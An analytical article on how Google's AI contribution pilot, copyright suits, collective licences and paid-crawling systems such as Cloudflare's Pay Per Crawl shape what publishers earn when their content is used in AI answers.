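Google's other test, its AI contribution pilot, comes closer to what publishers have been asking for. It pays websites when their content contributes materially to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. About 100 publishers were taking part by late September 2026, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*.

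Several small and midsize participants said Google's payments equaled about 0.1% of their advertising revenue. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, reports that some smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months. Another publisher had received $50,000 to $60,000, and one was on pace for more than $1 million a year. The top earner is almost certainly getting a much higher rate, since at 0.1% it would need more than $1 billion in annual advertising revenue to earn that much.

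Suppose a site would earn $10 million a year from advertising without AI Overviews, half of it from people arriving through Google Search. If AI Overviews reduce those visits by 15%, roughly the average implied by Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the site loses $750,000. At 0.1%, the pilot would pay the site about $9,000, or just over 1% of the loss.

Google does not seem to have published the rules for joining or a list of participants. Earnings appear in Search Console, but publishers say they are hard to follow from month to month and that Google hasn't explained what counts as a meaningful contribution. Google could, for example, count citations or estimate how much worse the answer would have been without a page, and these methods can give very different results. If five sites report the same product recall, an answer might cite all five but be just as good if any one were left out, so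 the second method could value each at zero.

The early payments fit that second method, though they don't prove Google uses it. Participants said niche subjects with less competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. If Google does use it, a general news site would earn little even if Google used its pages often, because many other sites cover the same stories.

### Why Google would pay for pages it can already use

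Neil Vogel, the chief executive of People Inc., said in 2025 that blocking AI crawlers had led several companies to negotiate. He couldn't block Google in the same way without losing the company's search traffic.

Google still has reasons to pay publishers. It may want paywalled stories, faster feeds, longer excerpts or permission to train its models on their work. It may also want to show the CMA and the European Commission that the market is working. In June 2026 Google accepted that publishers need a "new value exchange" (Brooker, 2026, *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*). A voluntary programme lets Google choose the partners and the price, which it couldn't do under an order.

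**The dismissal** gave Google less reason to settle with publishers over antitrust claims, at least until somebody brings a stronger complaint.

Google nevertheless kept signing deals. Reach announced an agreement covering its UK and Irish titles two weeks after the ruling (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*). The next day Google said that its News AI pilot had grown to more than 400 publications, including Axios and CNN. The new partners give Google "enhanced content rights" in return for payment, on undisclosed terms (BNN Bloomberg (2026), in *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program*). Both sides probably began negotiating well before 30 September, so these deals are weak evidence of how the ruling affected prices. Neither Penske nor Chegg appears to have announced a deal with Google since losing.

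The opt-out switch gives most publishers less bargaining power than the CMA hopes. The recipe site in the earlier example lost about 2% of its search visits when it alone opted out. If search visits brought in half its advertising revenue, opting out would cost it about 1% of that revenue, ten times the typical pilot payment. Google therefore doesn't need to pay such a site to stay.

**The copyright suits** could change Google's calculation more than either, because they could make it pay for content it has already taken. If a publisher registered 1,000 articles in time and has a one-in-ten chance of winning the $750 minimum on each, its claim has an expected value of $75,000 before legal costs, assuming the court counts every article separately. That is much more than many pilot participants have earned, although a publisher suing alone would quickly spend more than that on lawyers. If Judge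 Stein rejects OpenAI's fair use defence, particularly for grounding, Google would have a strong reason to buy licences before publishers sued it too. A ruling for OpenAI would have the opposite effect.

Google also has a legal reason to be careful about what it calls these payments, because a price it paid for content in AI answers would help publishers prove lost licence fees in court. Press Gazette notes that Google's first AI deals avoided the language of licensing. But if a court had to value this content, Google could cite the pilot's low payments as the going rate.

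Publishers that sign may give up some of this leverage, since a contract that permits training would make it hard to sue over later training on the same articles. They can still sue other companies. CNN, which has deals with Meta and Google, sued Perplexity in May 2026 after the two failed to agree on terms. In Denmark, an organisation representing publishers took OpenAI to court because, it said, the company had declined meaningful negotiations and then refused talks with a government-appointed mediator.

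### Small publishers and collective licences

AI companies have little reason to negotiate individually with thousands of small sites, because each contract needs lawyers and the articles may add little to what the companies can get elsewhere. Madhav Chinnappa, who used to manage Google's relations with news publishers, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, while Google signs a few more. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, most news publishers can't afford formal deals or lawsuits. Publishers can share the cost by suing together, and in June 2026 the publishers of nearly 400 local and regional newspapers jointly sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

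Collective licences can spread the cost of negotiating. The News/Media Alliance has arranged opt-in contracts for its members with ProRata and with Bria, an AI company that will pay them according to how often its product uses their work. Microsoft is building a marketplace where publishers offer content and AI companies pay for each use, with its own Copilot as the first buyer.

In November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective scheme compared to Spotify. Deck (2026) notes in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that the scheme gives different weights to different uses. Checking a fact against an article may earn its publisher less than a more substantial use, and payment also depends on whether the answer credits the publisher. This ties payment to an article's contribution more closely than a flat fee does. But the comparison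 with Spotify also points to a weakness, since small sources that share a pool with many others can get very little even if the total is large.

Other publishers are working on common technical standards. One group, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) coalition, gained *The New York Times*, Agence France-Presse and *The Economist* in October 2026 and has more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to InternetUA's *CNN і Google уклали угоду щодо ШІ в журналістиці* (2026). The Dutch-Belgian publisher DPG Media also joined that month, after Mediahuis (de Goeij, 2026, *Na Mediahuis treedt ook DPG Media toe tot de SPUR-coalitie*). Shared standards would make it cheaper to write licences and check how companies use articles, but they don't by themselves make anyone buy a licence.

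Buttle told the Reuters Institute that publishers are too fragmented to have much influence over such standards, while a few AI companies have "endless resources" to shape the market. A collective licence strengthens publishers' position only if enough of them join and buyers can't find substitutes outside it. A scheme that publishers can join or leave freely is safer under competition law than an agreement to withhold their work together.

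### Paid crawling and Googlebot

Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025, lets site owners state their terms in a form crawlers can read. A publisher can ask for attribution, a fee per crawl or a fee each time a model uses the page in an answer. BuzzFeed, Vox Media and USA Today's owner were among those that joined in its first months. Like robots.txt, though, the standard can't block a crawler that ignores it.

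Network providers can. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025 and started testing a system called Pay Per Crawl. It works in three steps:

1. An AI company's crawler requests a page.
2. Cloudflare refuses to deliver it and replies with the publisher's price.
3. If the crawler agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the AI company and passes the money on.

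Even a tiny publisher can use this without negotiating, but the price covers only the crawl. If a company pays one cent to crawl an article and then uses its stored copy in 100,000 answers, the publisher earns one cent, whereas it would earn $1,000 at one cent per use. To make up the difference, a publisher would have to charge far more per crawl for its most useful pages, without knowing in advance which ones those will be.

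Blocking also encourages companies to get the text in other ways. They can disguise their crawlers as ordinary visitors, or take the story from other sites that may have copied or summarised it. Network providers can detect many disguised bots but probably not all.

These systems do little about Google. Cloudflare could block Googlebot like any other crawler, but the publisher would then lose its ordinary search listing. Google could agree to pay per crawl, but it has no need to while publishers let Googlebot in for free. Publishers that want to stay in search therefore have to rely on the opt-out switch, which Google applies after it has copied the page.
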